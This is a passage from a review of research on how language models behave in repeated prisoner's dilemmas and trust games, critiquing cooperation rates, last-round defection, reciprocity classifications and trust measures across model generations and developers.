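Cooperation rates measured against different pools of opponents are not comparable, because a player's rate can change even when its strategy doesn't. In a ten-round game, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in all ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates, but only in the first round with a partner who always defects. Its cooperation rate is 55% if its partners are split evenly between the two types, and 82% if 80% of them are cooperators.

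The frontier models played against fairly cooperative opponents. Judging by the supplement's descriptions, tit-for-tat would cooperate in 74% to 79% of rounds against the 13 programs. This is a range because the supplement omits the first moves of two programs. The four frontier Claude models cooperated slightly less, at 69% to 71.5%, though their rates also cover the six games that are not prisoner's dilemmas. The cheaper models played one another much of the time, and several of them hardly ever cooperate.

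Claude Haiku 4.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to cooperate both after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected, yet its overall cooperation rate was nearly nine points lower. Most of this gap arises because Haiku's partners had cooperated in 50% of earlier rounds and GPT-5.4's in 66%.

The same problem affects the gap between Anthropic's cheap and frontier models. Haiku cooperates about 40% of the time with or without thinking mode, some 30 points below the frontier Claude models, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. The gap with equally cooperative partners can be estimated from the published cooperation rates after a partner cooperates and after it defects. It would be about 12 points if every Claude model's partners cooperated half of the time, and about 17 if they cooperated 72% of the time, as the frontier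 models' partners did. Roughly half of the gap therefore seems to come from the partners. This estimate may correct too much, because tit-for-tat partners cooperate in response to cooperation, so a more cooperative model is partly responsible for how often its partners cooperate.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, changed the partner deliberately. They had Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o play 20 rounds with scripted partners. One script was generous, always rewarding cooperation and often overlooking defection. The other was extortionate and cooperated just enough to keep the model's cooperation worthwhile. Cooperation averaged 74% with the generous script and was far lower with the extortionate one. de Melo and colleagues also varied the partner's stated reputation and a picture of its facial expression,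 but for all three models the script had the largest effect.

Affonso puts the human baseline for cooperation at about 37%, but that is the average for prisoner's dilemmas played once, whereas the models played ten rounds with the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Compared with the 56.1% figure, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro look ordinary rather than unusually cooperative.

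### Change across model generations

The evidence for change between generations is stronger, because many of the compared models played under the same experimental design. The table lists each series from oldest to newest.

| Series | Opponents | Cooperation rate | After the partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | Models and programs | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% | 67.2%, 62.9%, 10.5% |
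| GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | Models and programs | 15.1%, 1.5% | 35.0%, 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | Models and programs | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% | 12.5%, 54.0%, 83.6% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | Programs only | 53.7%, 23.0%, 48.4% | 72.2%, 34.0%, 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programs only | 56.2%, 35.7% | 77.5%, 62.8% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while Google's Flash models became much more cooperative. The same trends appear in just the rounds that followed a partner's cooperation, so different partners can't explain them. But neither trend holds for the larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3 and nearly as often as GPT-4.1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less often than Gemini 3 Pro. The abstract mentions only OpenAI's fall and Google's rise.

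GPT-4o Mini defected in 49.7% of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 93.7%, a little under twice as often. A company that relied on the older model's willingness to cooperate would notice the change quickly after upgrading. But Affonso overstates the difference in warning that such a company would find that the new model "defects 33 times more frequently". The figure of 33 is the ratio between GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate and GPT-5 Nano's.

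The starting point of Google's rise may be specific to this prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 8.3% of rounds in Affonso's games, but in somewhere between 43% and 57% of rounds in the experiment by de Melo and colleagues. The partners can't be the main reason for the gap, because the model cooperated in only 13% of first rounds in Affonso's games, before any partner had moved. But the prompts differed a great deal. The de Melo experiment used a cover story and instructions written for human participants, and showed the model a face after every round.

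Results from another method show much less change. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked models to write complete strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and to turn them into programs. Twelve players then competed in a simulated population, where attitudes that scored well spread until only one was left. With strategies by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the aggressive attitude took over in 2% of 500 runs and the cooperative one in 49%, compared with 4% and 49% in an earlier study using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cooperative attitude took over in 53% of runs with GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies, the same share as with ChatGPT-4o's.

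These results don't contradict the fall among OpenAI's small models. Zúñiga Bolívar did not test GPT-5 Mini or GPT-5 Nano, and told the models which attitude to write strategies for. The method therefore mostly measures how well a model can write an aggressive strategy when asked, and gives little evidence of whether it would choose to be aggressive.

### The last round

Affonso also reports cooperation round by round for selected models.

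| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 62.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 64.4% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 65.5% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 32.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 50.0% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
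| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The paper sorts models into three types. "Terminal cooperators" still cooperate in more than half of last rounds. "Strategic exploiters" cooperate in more than half of ninth rounds and fewer than 10% of tenth rounds. "Unconditional defectors" stay below 20% throughout. Several models fit none of these definitions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation drops by almost half in the last round, although the abstract reports 57% cooperation for Anthropic's frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 stop cooperating as abruptly as Gemini 3 Pro does, but they cooperate in too few ninth rounds to count as strategic exploiters.

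The last-round defections are hard to dispute, since Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in over half of ninth rounds and in none of its 61 tenth rounds. GPT-5 had likewise defected only in the tenth round of the five-model games. Affonso compares this with the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, in which a player cooperates to earn trust and then exploits it at the end. A simpler explanation fits equally well. The model may treat the last round as a game played once, and Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in such games. Under either explanation, the model takes only the first step of backward induction. The second step would be to defect in the ninth round too, but Gemini 3 Pro cooperated there exactly as often as in the eighth.

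Claude's cooperation in the last round is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, noting that they still mention fairness and mutual benefit in the tenth round, but concedes that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. The rates alone don't show which explanation is right. Against the 13 programs, a tit-for-tat program that ignores the round number would cooperate in 58% to 73% of tenth rounds, and so count as a terminal cooperator. It would also drop from 100% in the first round to 58% to 73% in the second, because some of its opponents open with a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to 71% in the second round. The paper doesn't split last-round rates by the partner's ninth move, so it's unclear how far Claude departs from plain reciprocity.

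The second experiment by de Melo and colleagues provides a partial check with the newer models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Depending on the model, behavior in the last of the 20 rounds ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection. Recent models therefore also differ in the last round when the prompt and partners are different.

Comparisons with backward induction make sense only if the players know when the game will end, and Affonso's prompts tell them this. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrected its first version on this point. Its games lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts gave only the number of the current round. The models' cooperation rates stayed at 89% to 95% until the end, and the corrected version no longer treats this as a departure from equilibrium.

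Some models may be too weak to use that information. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no last-round defection in any of the locally run models it tested. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, cooperated more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed, while the smaller ones responded the same way in both cases. The paper suggests that backward induction may need a larger model. But size can't be the whole explanation, since in the last round GPT-4.1 almost always defects and Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperates.

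### After a partner's cooperation or defection

Nearly all of the models cooperated more often after a partner's cooperation than after a defection. Affonso classifies them by these two rates. A "strict reciprocator" cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. A "grudge-holder" also cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection. The paper places the Claude models in the first group and Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the second.

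GPT-4.1 forgave 1.5% of defections and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%, which makes both grudge-holders by the paper's own rule, yet the paper classes only Gemini 3 Pro of the two as a grudge-holder and GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator. The distinction also rests on very small counts. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 8 of the 179 rounds that followed a defection, Gemini 3 Pro in about 5 of 181, and GPT-4.1 in about 3 of 195. One of the paper's illustrations is also misleading, because it shows Claude Opus 4.6 cooperating after a defection as if this were typical of the model.

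The two rates cannot distinguish the strategies that the paper associates with these categories, and more data would not change that. Affonso likens the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and the grudge-holders to grim trigger. But a pure tit-for-tat player never cooperates immediately after its partner defects, so the rule would classify it as a grudge-holder. Tit-for-tat cooperates again after the partner returns to cooperation, whereas grim trigger keeps defecting. Telling them apart requires knowing the player's own last move as well as the partner's, as in the five-question experiments.

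Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that appears in both sets of results, and they differ sharply. In the earlier results, which used imagined rounds, it cooperated 98% to 100% of the time when its partner had cooperated. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% of the time after a defection. A habit of picking the first option may have inflated the earlier figures, but it can't explain the new ones, because the options were shuffled and the habit would lead to cooperation about half of the time. If the letters did change meaning between rounds, Llama may have misread the history. Affonso considers contrarian reasoning learned from the training text, or a side effect of later training, and leaves the question open.

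### Whether training explains the differences

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, ahead of model size, reasoning ability and generation. The table cited as evidence contains only averages and ranges, and some of the averages are wrong. For example, it lists a mean of 55.2% for Anthropic's six models, but their individual rates average 60.2%.

Differences between developers account for about 40% of the variation between models, calculated from the 25 published rates. Seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, so 40% is weak evidence that developers matter. Rates for OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%, and for Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. All these comparisons also mix the two designs.

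The wording of the models' reasoning is some evidence that Anthropic's models share a style. Affonso scored each model's vocabulary from −1 to 1, with a positive score if it was closer to that of the same developer's models than to that of other developers' models. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60. Affonso suggests that constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models to follow written principles, may produce more consistent behavior than other developers' methods. But models can share a vocabulary without sharing a strategy, and Affonso acknowledges that observational data cannot identify the cause. Testing the suggestion would require versions of one model that differ only in their training, playing the same games against the same opponents.

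## Smaller tournaments and games between models and people

The same two models can settle into either cooperation or defection when they replay a game under the same rules. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which they call a trust game. They printed ten complete games between Google's Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Five were cooperative from start to finish, and the other five collapsed into defection.

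### Ten games between Gemini and DeepSeek

Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player lost 1 point and the other gained 3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 3. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, so the players could expect five rounds on average. Both players saw every earlier move.

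| Rounds | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini's points | DeepSeek's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | C throughout | C throughout | 24 | 24 |
| 8 | C throughout | C throughout | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | C throughout | C throughout | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | C throughout | C throughout | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | C throughout | C throughout | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | C D D D D D | D C D D D D | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | C D D D D D | D C D C D C | 8 | 0 |
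| 12 | C D D C, then D | D D C, then D | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | C D D D D | D D D D D | −1 | 3 |
| 8 | C D D D D D D D | D C D D D D D D | 2 | 2 |

Gemini always opened with cooperation, and DeepSeek's opening move decided how each game went. When DeepSeek also opened with cooperation, neither model ever defected, although two of those games lasted only two rounds, too few to test much. When DeepSeek opened with defection, the two models never cooperated in the same round.

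DeepSeek's choice in the first round can't have been a response to Gemini, because Gemini hadn't made a move yet. DeepSeek opened with defection in two of the five games where it was listed first and three of the five where it was listed second, so its position doesn't explain the choice either. The most likely explanation is randomness in how the model generates its answers. Five defections in ten openings are compatible with any underlying rate from about 20% to 80%, so they don't show that DeepSeek tends to open with defection half the time.

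After a bad opening, DeepSeek's cooperative moves gave Gemini five chances to reciprocate, but Gemini did so only once. By then DeepSeek had gone back to defecting, and neither model cooperated again in the remaining eight rounds. Affonso's published rates for Gemini 3 Flash could not distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger. These games suggest something closer to grim trigger, since a tit-for-tat player would have reciprocated all five times.

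The opening defections lowered the models' scores. Each model earned 12 points over the 37 rounds of the collapsed games, or about 0.3 a round, compared with 2 a round in the others. The defections would also have been hard to justify beforehand. With these payoffs, the expected score against a grim trigger partner is 10 points for playing grim trigger and 3 for always defecting. Against a constant defector, the expected scores are −1 and 0. If the partner must be one of these two types, cooperating is therefore the better choice when the chance of a grim trigger partner is above 12.5%.

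The prompt may have contributed to DeepSeek's defection. As printed, it names the moves COOPERATE and DEFECT, which Pal and colleagues deliberately avoided, and includes an instruction to maximize expected payoff without listing the payoffs. It also requires a one-word answer, so there is no record of why DeepSeek defected.

Most games in the tournament had higher scores than the printed Gemini–DeepSeek games, which average only 1.06 points a round. Yue and colleagues entered six models, along with tit-for-tat and grim trigger programs for comparison. Qwen3-Max, from Alibaba, had the highest average at 1.867 points a round, and DeepSeek had the lowest at 1.648. In this game, the average score of all players is twice their average cooperation rate, so between 82% and 93% of all moves must have been cooperative.

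Only Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 Mini (1.836) scored higher than both programs, grim trigger (1.811) and tit-for-tat (1.782). Yue and colleagues conclude that most models have substantial room to improve. But if every pair played ten games of about five rounds, as these two did, three or four more collapsed games would have dropped Qwen3-Max below tit-for-tat, so the ranking may depend largely on a few opening moves.

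The same caution applies to Yue and colleagues' test of game length, which varied δ from 0.70 to 0.95. Most models scored best at about 0.925, or 13 expected rounds, and longer games helped some models and hurt others. The researchers suggest that long games introduce instability, but in theory a longer future only makes cooperation easier to sustain. Chance differences in how the games opened could produce the same pattern.

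### Tournaments in the tradition of Axelrod

Tournaments like this one go back to Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who had computer programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other in 1980. Tit-for-tat beat far more elaborate programs to win. However, no strategy is best against every set of opponents, so a tournament's ranking holds only for the opponents the players faced.

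In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments that mixed language models with programs like Axelrod's. Six of them started with 24 players, two copies each of ten programs and two models. Everyone played everyone else with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Strategies that scored well gained copies and those that scored badly lost them. The new population then played again, for five phases in all. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and wrote a short explanation before each one.

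The models were small or old even when the tournaments were run. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash played in the two "basic" tournaments. The "advanced" models were GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both cheaper versions of larger models. The only Claude model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, which played in one tournament. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models the same developers sell now.

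| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Basic | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Advanced | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Advanced | 10%, with a random player added in every phase | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| Advanced | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Advanced | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| Advanced, with Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% |

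The models' cooperation rates differed most clearly when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round. The 25% chance of continuing was well below the 50% needed for cooperation with these payoffs. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating, in line with theory, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than in any other tournament without Claude. GPT-4o Mini had died out by the third phase. The final population was 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of suspicious tit-for-tat, which also opens with defection. These winners were in a low-trust equilibrium, earning little more than 1 point a round from each other.

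Payne and Alloui-Cros find it intriguing that the two models' average scores in this tournament were so close, at 2.207 for Gemini and 2.171 for GPT-4o Mini, but the averages cover different phases. GPT-4o Mini played only while there were still many cooperators, whereas Gemini's average includes the later phases, when nearly everyone defected.

The models' written reasons fit this difference, though they don't explain it. Two other language models sorted a tenth of the reasons by whether they mentioned how long the game might last. In the 75% tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 sampled reasons mentioned it, compared with only 3 of GPT-4o Mini's 10. GPT-4o Mini once noted the 75% chance of ending and cooperated anyway, because this "could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds". Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that such reasoning drives the decisions, but the evidence is mixed.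 In the ordinary 10% tournaments, Gemini cooperated 87% of the time when it mentioned the length of the game and 85% when it didn't. Testing the claim would require changing the reasoning and seeing whether the move changed too.

### How stable the "fingerprints" are

Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round, which they call a strategic fingerprint. In the tournament with Claude, the three models had similar cooperation rates but reacted very differently after one player exploited the other. After being exploited, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%. When they had exploited a partner, the rates were 64.7%, 32.3% and 15.9%, respectively.

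GPT-4o Mini and Gemini rank in the same order in every tournament with the advanced models, but their rates vary a great deal. In the ordinary 10% tournament, GPT-4o Mini cooperated after being exploited only 15.5% of the time, a third of its rate in the tournament with Claude. Both tournaments used the same model, prompt and chance of ending, and only the opponents differed. The fingerprint counts a single defection after a long run of cooperation as the same outcome as a fifth defection in a row, although the situations are different.

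For the same reason, Gemini's higher cooperation rate in that tournament is weak evidence that it is adaptable. Payne and Alloui-Cros see it as adaptable and suggest that it cooperated more once it realized that its opponents were not simple automatons. The prompt contained only the rules, the chance of the match ending and the moves so far in that match. Gemini could infer something about a partner from its moves, but a field with fewer defectors would also raise the cooperation rate of a plain tit-for-tat program.

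GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also played in Affonso's battery of ten-round games, where they cooperated in 50.3% and 28.5% of rounds, respectively. GPT-4o Mini was again more cooperative, but both rates were far lower than the 77% to 96% the models reached here at a 10% or 25% chance of ending. The announced last round, the neutral letters, and the different games and opponents in Affonso's battery could all have contributed to the gap.

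The population results are less reliable than the cooperation rates, because each tournament ran only once and the groups were tiny. With the advanced models and a 25% chance of ending, the population didn't change in five phases, and Payne and Alloui-Cros call this level an "equilibrium sweet spot". But their reproduction rule squares each strategy's score relative to the average and rounds the number of copies, so a group of two stays at two unless it scores about 12% above the average or 13% below it. The tournament hardly selected for anything, since even the player that moved at random kept both of its copies.

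The rounding also affects the comparison between Claude and GPT-4o Mini. Their tournament started with four copies of each player, and Claude finished with five and GPT-4o Mini with three. GPT-4o Mini had five copies until the third phase and then lost two at once, probably because of rounding. When rounding leaves the population too large, the rule removes the whole surplus from the lowest-scoring group, which can lose several copies over a trivial difference in score. To shrink that much on its score alone, GPT-4o Mini would have had to earn at least 16% less than the average.

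The seven tournaments illustrate how much a strategy's success depends on the strategies it competes against. With the basic models and a 10% chance of ending, win-stay, lose-shift grew from two copies to six, and grim trigger from two to five. With the advanced models, neither grew, and the largest group (seven copies) was a program that estimates which of four simple strategies its partner is using and plays the best reply. Tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments, stayed at two copies both times.

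### Earlier models against fixed opponents

Researchers had already tested models against simple programs in 2023 and 2024, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (first released in 2023, published in a journal in 2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had five models play games with an announced length of ten rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points and mutual defection 5. A lone defector got 10 and a lone cooperator 0.

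One opponent was a program that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in all nine remaining rounds. It did much the same when Akata and colleagues reordered or renamed the options, added a cover story or made the game longer. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected from the start.

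GPT-4 scored more by holding a grudge. It earned 90 points and the program 10, whereas each would have earned 74 if GPT-4 had gone back to cooperating in the third round. The program never retaliates, so a player who cares only about points should keep defecting until the end. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 would hold a grudge against a partner who could retaliate. GPT-4 did forgive when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and in the 2023 preprint it then cooperated again from the third round.

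GPT-4 was never the first to defect, so it cooperated in all ten rounds with a copy of itself and with every opponent that always cooperated. Claude 2 defected in 80% to 90% of rounds against every opponent, and Llama 2 70B never defected. In Affonso's battery, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative of 25 models, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in only 19.9% of rounds. The prompts were similar, so how one model plays is a poor guide to how the same developer's next model will play.

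OpenAI's later models differ from GPT-4 and from one another. In the five-question experiments, GPT-4o still answered like a grim trigger player, while GPT-5 always returned to cooperation after mutual defection. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 didn't change its behavior in the last round, but in later experiments GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost always defected in that round.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used much longer games and unpredictable opponents. Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo each played 100-round games against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and each pairing played 100 games. All three models tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 remained forgiving if the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated.

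A random opponent's moves don't depend on what its partner does, so cooperating with it can't earn cooperation in return. Defecting in every round would have scored best at every level of hostility. The experiment measured how much unprovoked defection a model tolerated, and judged by points, Llama 3 played better than the two "nicer" models. The title's comparison with people is also indirect, because Fontana and colleagues took their human benchmark from earlier literature and had no people play against these programs.

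They did, however, check whether each model understood the game it was playing, which most studies take for granted. A model that misreads the record of play could look forgiving or vindictive by mistake. They asked about the payoffs, the moves in particular earlier rounds and the running totals. With the final prompt, the models answered most types of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time. An earlier prompt left out the totals, and Llama 2 did much worse when it had to count moves and points itself.

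### People playing against GPT-4

Of these researchers, only Akata and colleagues had people play against a language model. They recruited 195 participants online and paid them a cent for each point. They told participants that they would face either a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of a coordination game in which the two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones.

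About half of the participants played against GPT-4 with the usual prompt, and the rest played against a version that had to predict the participant's next move before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, predicting first slightly increased the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated, but Akata and colleagues found no difference in the participants' scores. The benefit was larger in the coordination game, where both coordination and the participants' scores improved. Participants were also more likely to think that the predicting version was human.

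The experiment compared two ways of prompting GPT-4. No participant played against another person, so the results can't show whether people trust a model more or less than they trust each other. Participants were also unsure what they were playing against, unlike someone who knowingly deals with a company's AI agent.

### Fixed and changing partners

People cooperate less when their partners keep changing, as theory predicts, because a player who defects won't meet the same partner again to be punished. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Raina Gao and Tristan Raffo, October 2026) used this pattern to test whether models could stand in for human participants. Its human data came from an earlier 100-round experiment, in which 92 people who kept one partner cooperated in 56.1% of decisions, while 96 people with changing partners cooperated in 28.5%.

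Gao and Raffo ran the same game with five small open models. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round whether or not it had been told that its partner would change. Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B cooperated more than 87% of the time in both conditions, and Gemma's drop from 93% to 88% was the largest of any model. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-mini-MoE cooperated more when told that their partners would change, and Phi's cooperation rate rose from 28% to 50%.

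In the condition with changing partners, the prompt told the model that its opponent would change from round to round, but the model actually played a single agent with no memory of earlier rounds. People in the original experiment did meet different partners, each with their own experience. Each model also seems to have played only one 100-round game per condition, so Phi's rise could be partly chance. The prompt for fixed partners told the model that it was a human decision-maker with limited ability to work out the best strategy, so that condition tested how well a model could imitate a person as much as how it would play as itself.

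The result also can't be extended to current frontier models, because most of the five models were more than two years old when the paper came out and all are very small by today's standards. Some larger and newer models do play differently when there are no future rounds. In the five-question experiments, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 always cooperated in the first round of a repeated game and always defected in a single-round game, a larger drop in cooperation than the one between the two groups of people.

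## Trust games with investments, returns and promises

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player may defect because it expects the partner to defect or because it hopes to exploit a partner who will cooperate, and the move alone doesn't reveal which. The trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, separates these motives by having the players move in turn. A sender passes some of its money to a receiver, the experimenter triples the amount, and the receiver decides how much to give back. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness.

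### One round and many

Suppose both players start with 12 points, and the sender can send 0, 4, 8 or 12.

| Points sent | Points the receiver then holds | Share of these the sender needs back to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | – |
| 4 | 24 | 17% |
| 8 | 36 | 22% |
| 12 | 48 | 25% |

If the sender sends all 12 points and the receiver returns half of its 48, both end with 24, twice what they started with. In a single round, though, a receiver who cares only about points returns nothing. A sender who foresees this sends nothing, and both keep their 12 points.

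In a repeated version, the game continues with probability δ after each round, and the sender sends all 12 points every round until the receiver returns less than half. A receiver who always returns half earns 24 points a round, while one who keeps everything earns 48 points once and 12 a round after that. Returning half is at least as good when 24/(1 − δ) ≥ 48 + 12δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. The same selfish receiver would therefore return nothing in a single round but half in a long game, and a sender who understood this would send nothing in the first case and everything in the second. Behavior in a single round is thus a poor guide to trust or trustworthiness between lasting partners.

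Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) on this version of the game. They typed their prompts into the companies' public websites between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe models that are long out of date. They compared the chatbots with 82 women who had played the same games in an earlier experiment.

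| | Sent, single round | Returned, single round | Sent, first of six rounds | Returned, first of six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About half | 17% | Over 60% | 34% |
| ChatGPT-4 | About half | 32% | About half | 51% |
| Claude | About half | 23% | Over 60% | 21% |
| Bard | About half | 27% | About half | 17% |

All four sent about the same amount in a single-round game, but the amount they sent was a poor guide to how much they would return. People returned the least in the single-round game, but they returned twice as much in the first round of a six-round game with the same partner, more than Claude or Bard. Bard returned less in that first round than in the single-round game.

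Human senders also responded to their partners, raising their next transfer by about 14 points when a receiver returned 10 percentage points more. The models' transfers hardly changed, and Claude's fell by about 2 points. Ou and colleagues conclude that any such responses in the models looked random rather than stable. However, each request had the model play both sides of five complete six-round games, so it apparently wrote both players' moves in a single response. The results may therefore reflect how a chatbot fills in a list of games more than how it treats a partner. Telling the models to play selfishly or unselfishly changed the amounts at least twice as much as switching from one model to another.

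### What models expect a receiver to return

A sender's best move depends on how much it expects to get back. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured this expectation in 20 models. They call it a trustworthiness prior, meaning the belief a model holds, before seeing any evidence, about what receivers return. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, and members of the GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3.5, Llama and Qwen 2.5 series.

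Yan and colleagues used a chain of prompts in which each answer shapes the evidence in the next prompt. The first prompt describes five earlier pairs of players and how much each receiver got and returned. The model predicts the fraction that a new receiver will return. A program then uses this prediction as the chance that each dollar is returned, generates five new pairs at random, and puts them in a fresh prompt. The chain runs for 30 steps. Because each prompt contains only the latest five pairs, the influence of the starting evidence fades, while the model's own expectation affects every answer.

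Suppose that a model expects receivers to return 40%, and holds this belief as firmly as if it had watched receivers decide how much of 25 dollars to return. The five receivers in each prompt get a total of 75 dollars, so an ideal reasoner would give the evidence in the prompt three quarters of the weight. Starting from evidence that receivers return 90%, its answers would average 77.5% at the first step and 68% at the second. After ten steps, the average would be within 3 percentage points of 40%. Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains for each model, starting from return rates between 10% and 90%, and the chains typically settled within 20 steps.

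The method estimates the average of a model's belief more reliably than its spread. A chain reproduces the full spread only if each answer is a random draw from what the model believes at that point. Yan and colleagues describe each answer as the model's best single estimate. If so, the chain still settles around the right average but varies too little. In the example above, its standard deviation would be about a third too small.

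GPT-4.1 came closest to the human data, a meta-analysis in which receivers returned an average of 37.2% of the tripled amount. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.130. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns than people make. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two separate peaks. These percentages exclude the receiver's own starting money, whereas those of Ou and colleagues include it. Without that money, the 17% that people returned in Ou and colleagues' single-round game would be roughly 28%.

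The prompt that elicits the prior asks the model to imagine that it is a behavioral economist and to predict what "player B" will return, so despite its name, the prior does not directly measure the model's own trustworthiness. To test whether the prior also predicts a model's own returns, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play as the receiver after seeing one earlier exchange. Predictions based on its elicited prior had a typical error of 0.119, compared with 0.127 for the human prior and 0.161 for a prior that treats every return rate as equally likely. GPT-4.1's own prior did only slightly better than the human one, as expected given how similar the two are.

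The prior also changes with the description of the partner. GPT-4.1 expected a return of 29.8% to 44.7%, depending on who the sender was. A sender breaks even at 33.3%, so its predictions imply that some senders would lose money and others would make money.

### Three ways to build trust and three ways to measure it

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tried three ways to make one copy of a model trust another, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In the first, the two copies exchanged a few turns of small talk. In the second, the researchers gave the trusting copy a ready-made conversation, such as one between two gaming partners, as if it had already taken place. In the third, the researchers described the relationship in the trusting copy's system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), either alone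 or combined with small talk.

They then measured trust with a questionnaire, an investment test and a persuasion test. The questionnaire had 18 questions from a scale that psychologists use for couples, with scores for dependability, faith and predictability. The investment test had 36 questions, including versions of the trust game, with stakes of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. In the persuasion test, the other copy argued against an answer the model normally gives, and the researchers counted how often the model changed its answer. They used the same arguments with and without trust-building, so stronger arguments can't explain any difference.

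The measures disagreed even before any trust-building. In the table, the questionnaire column averages the three published scores.

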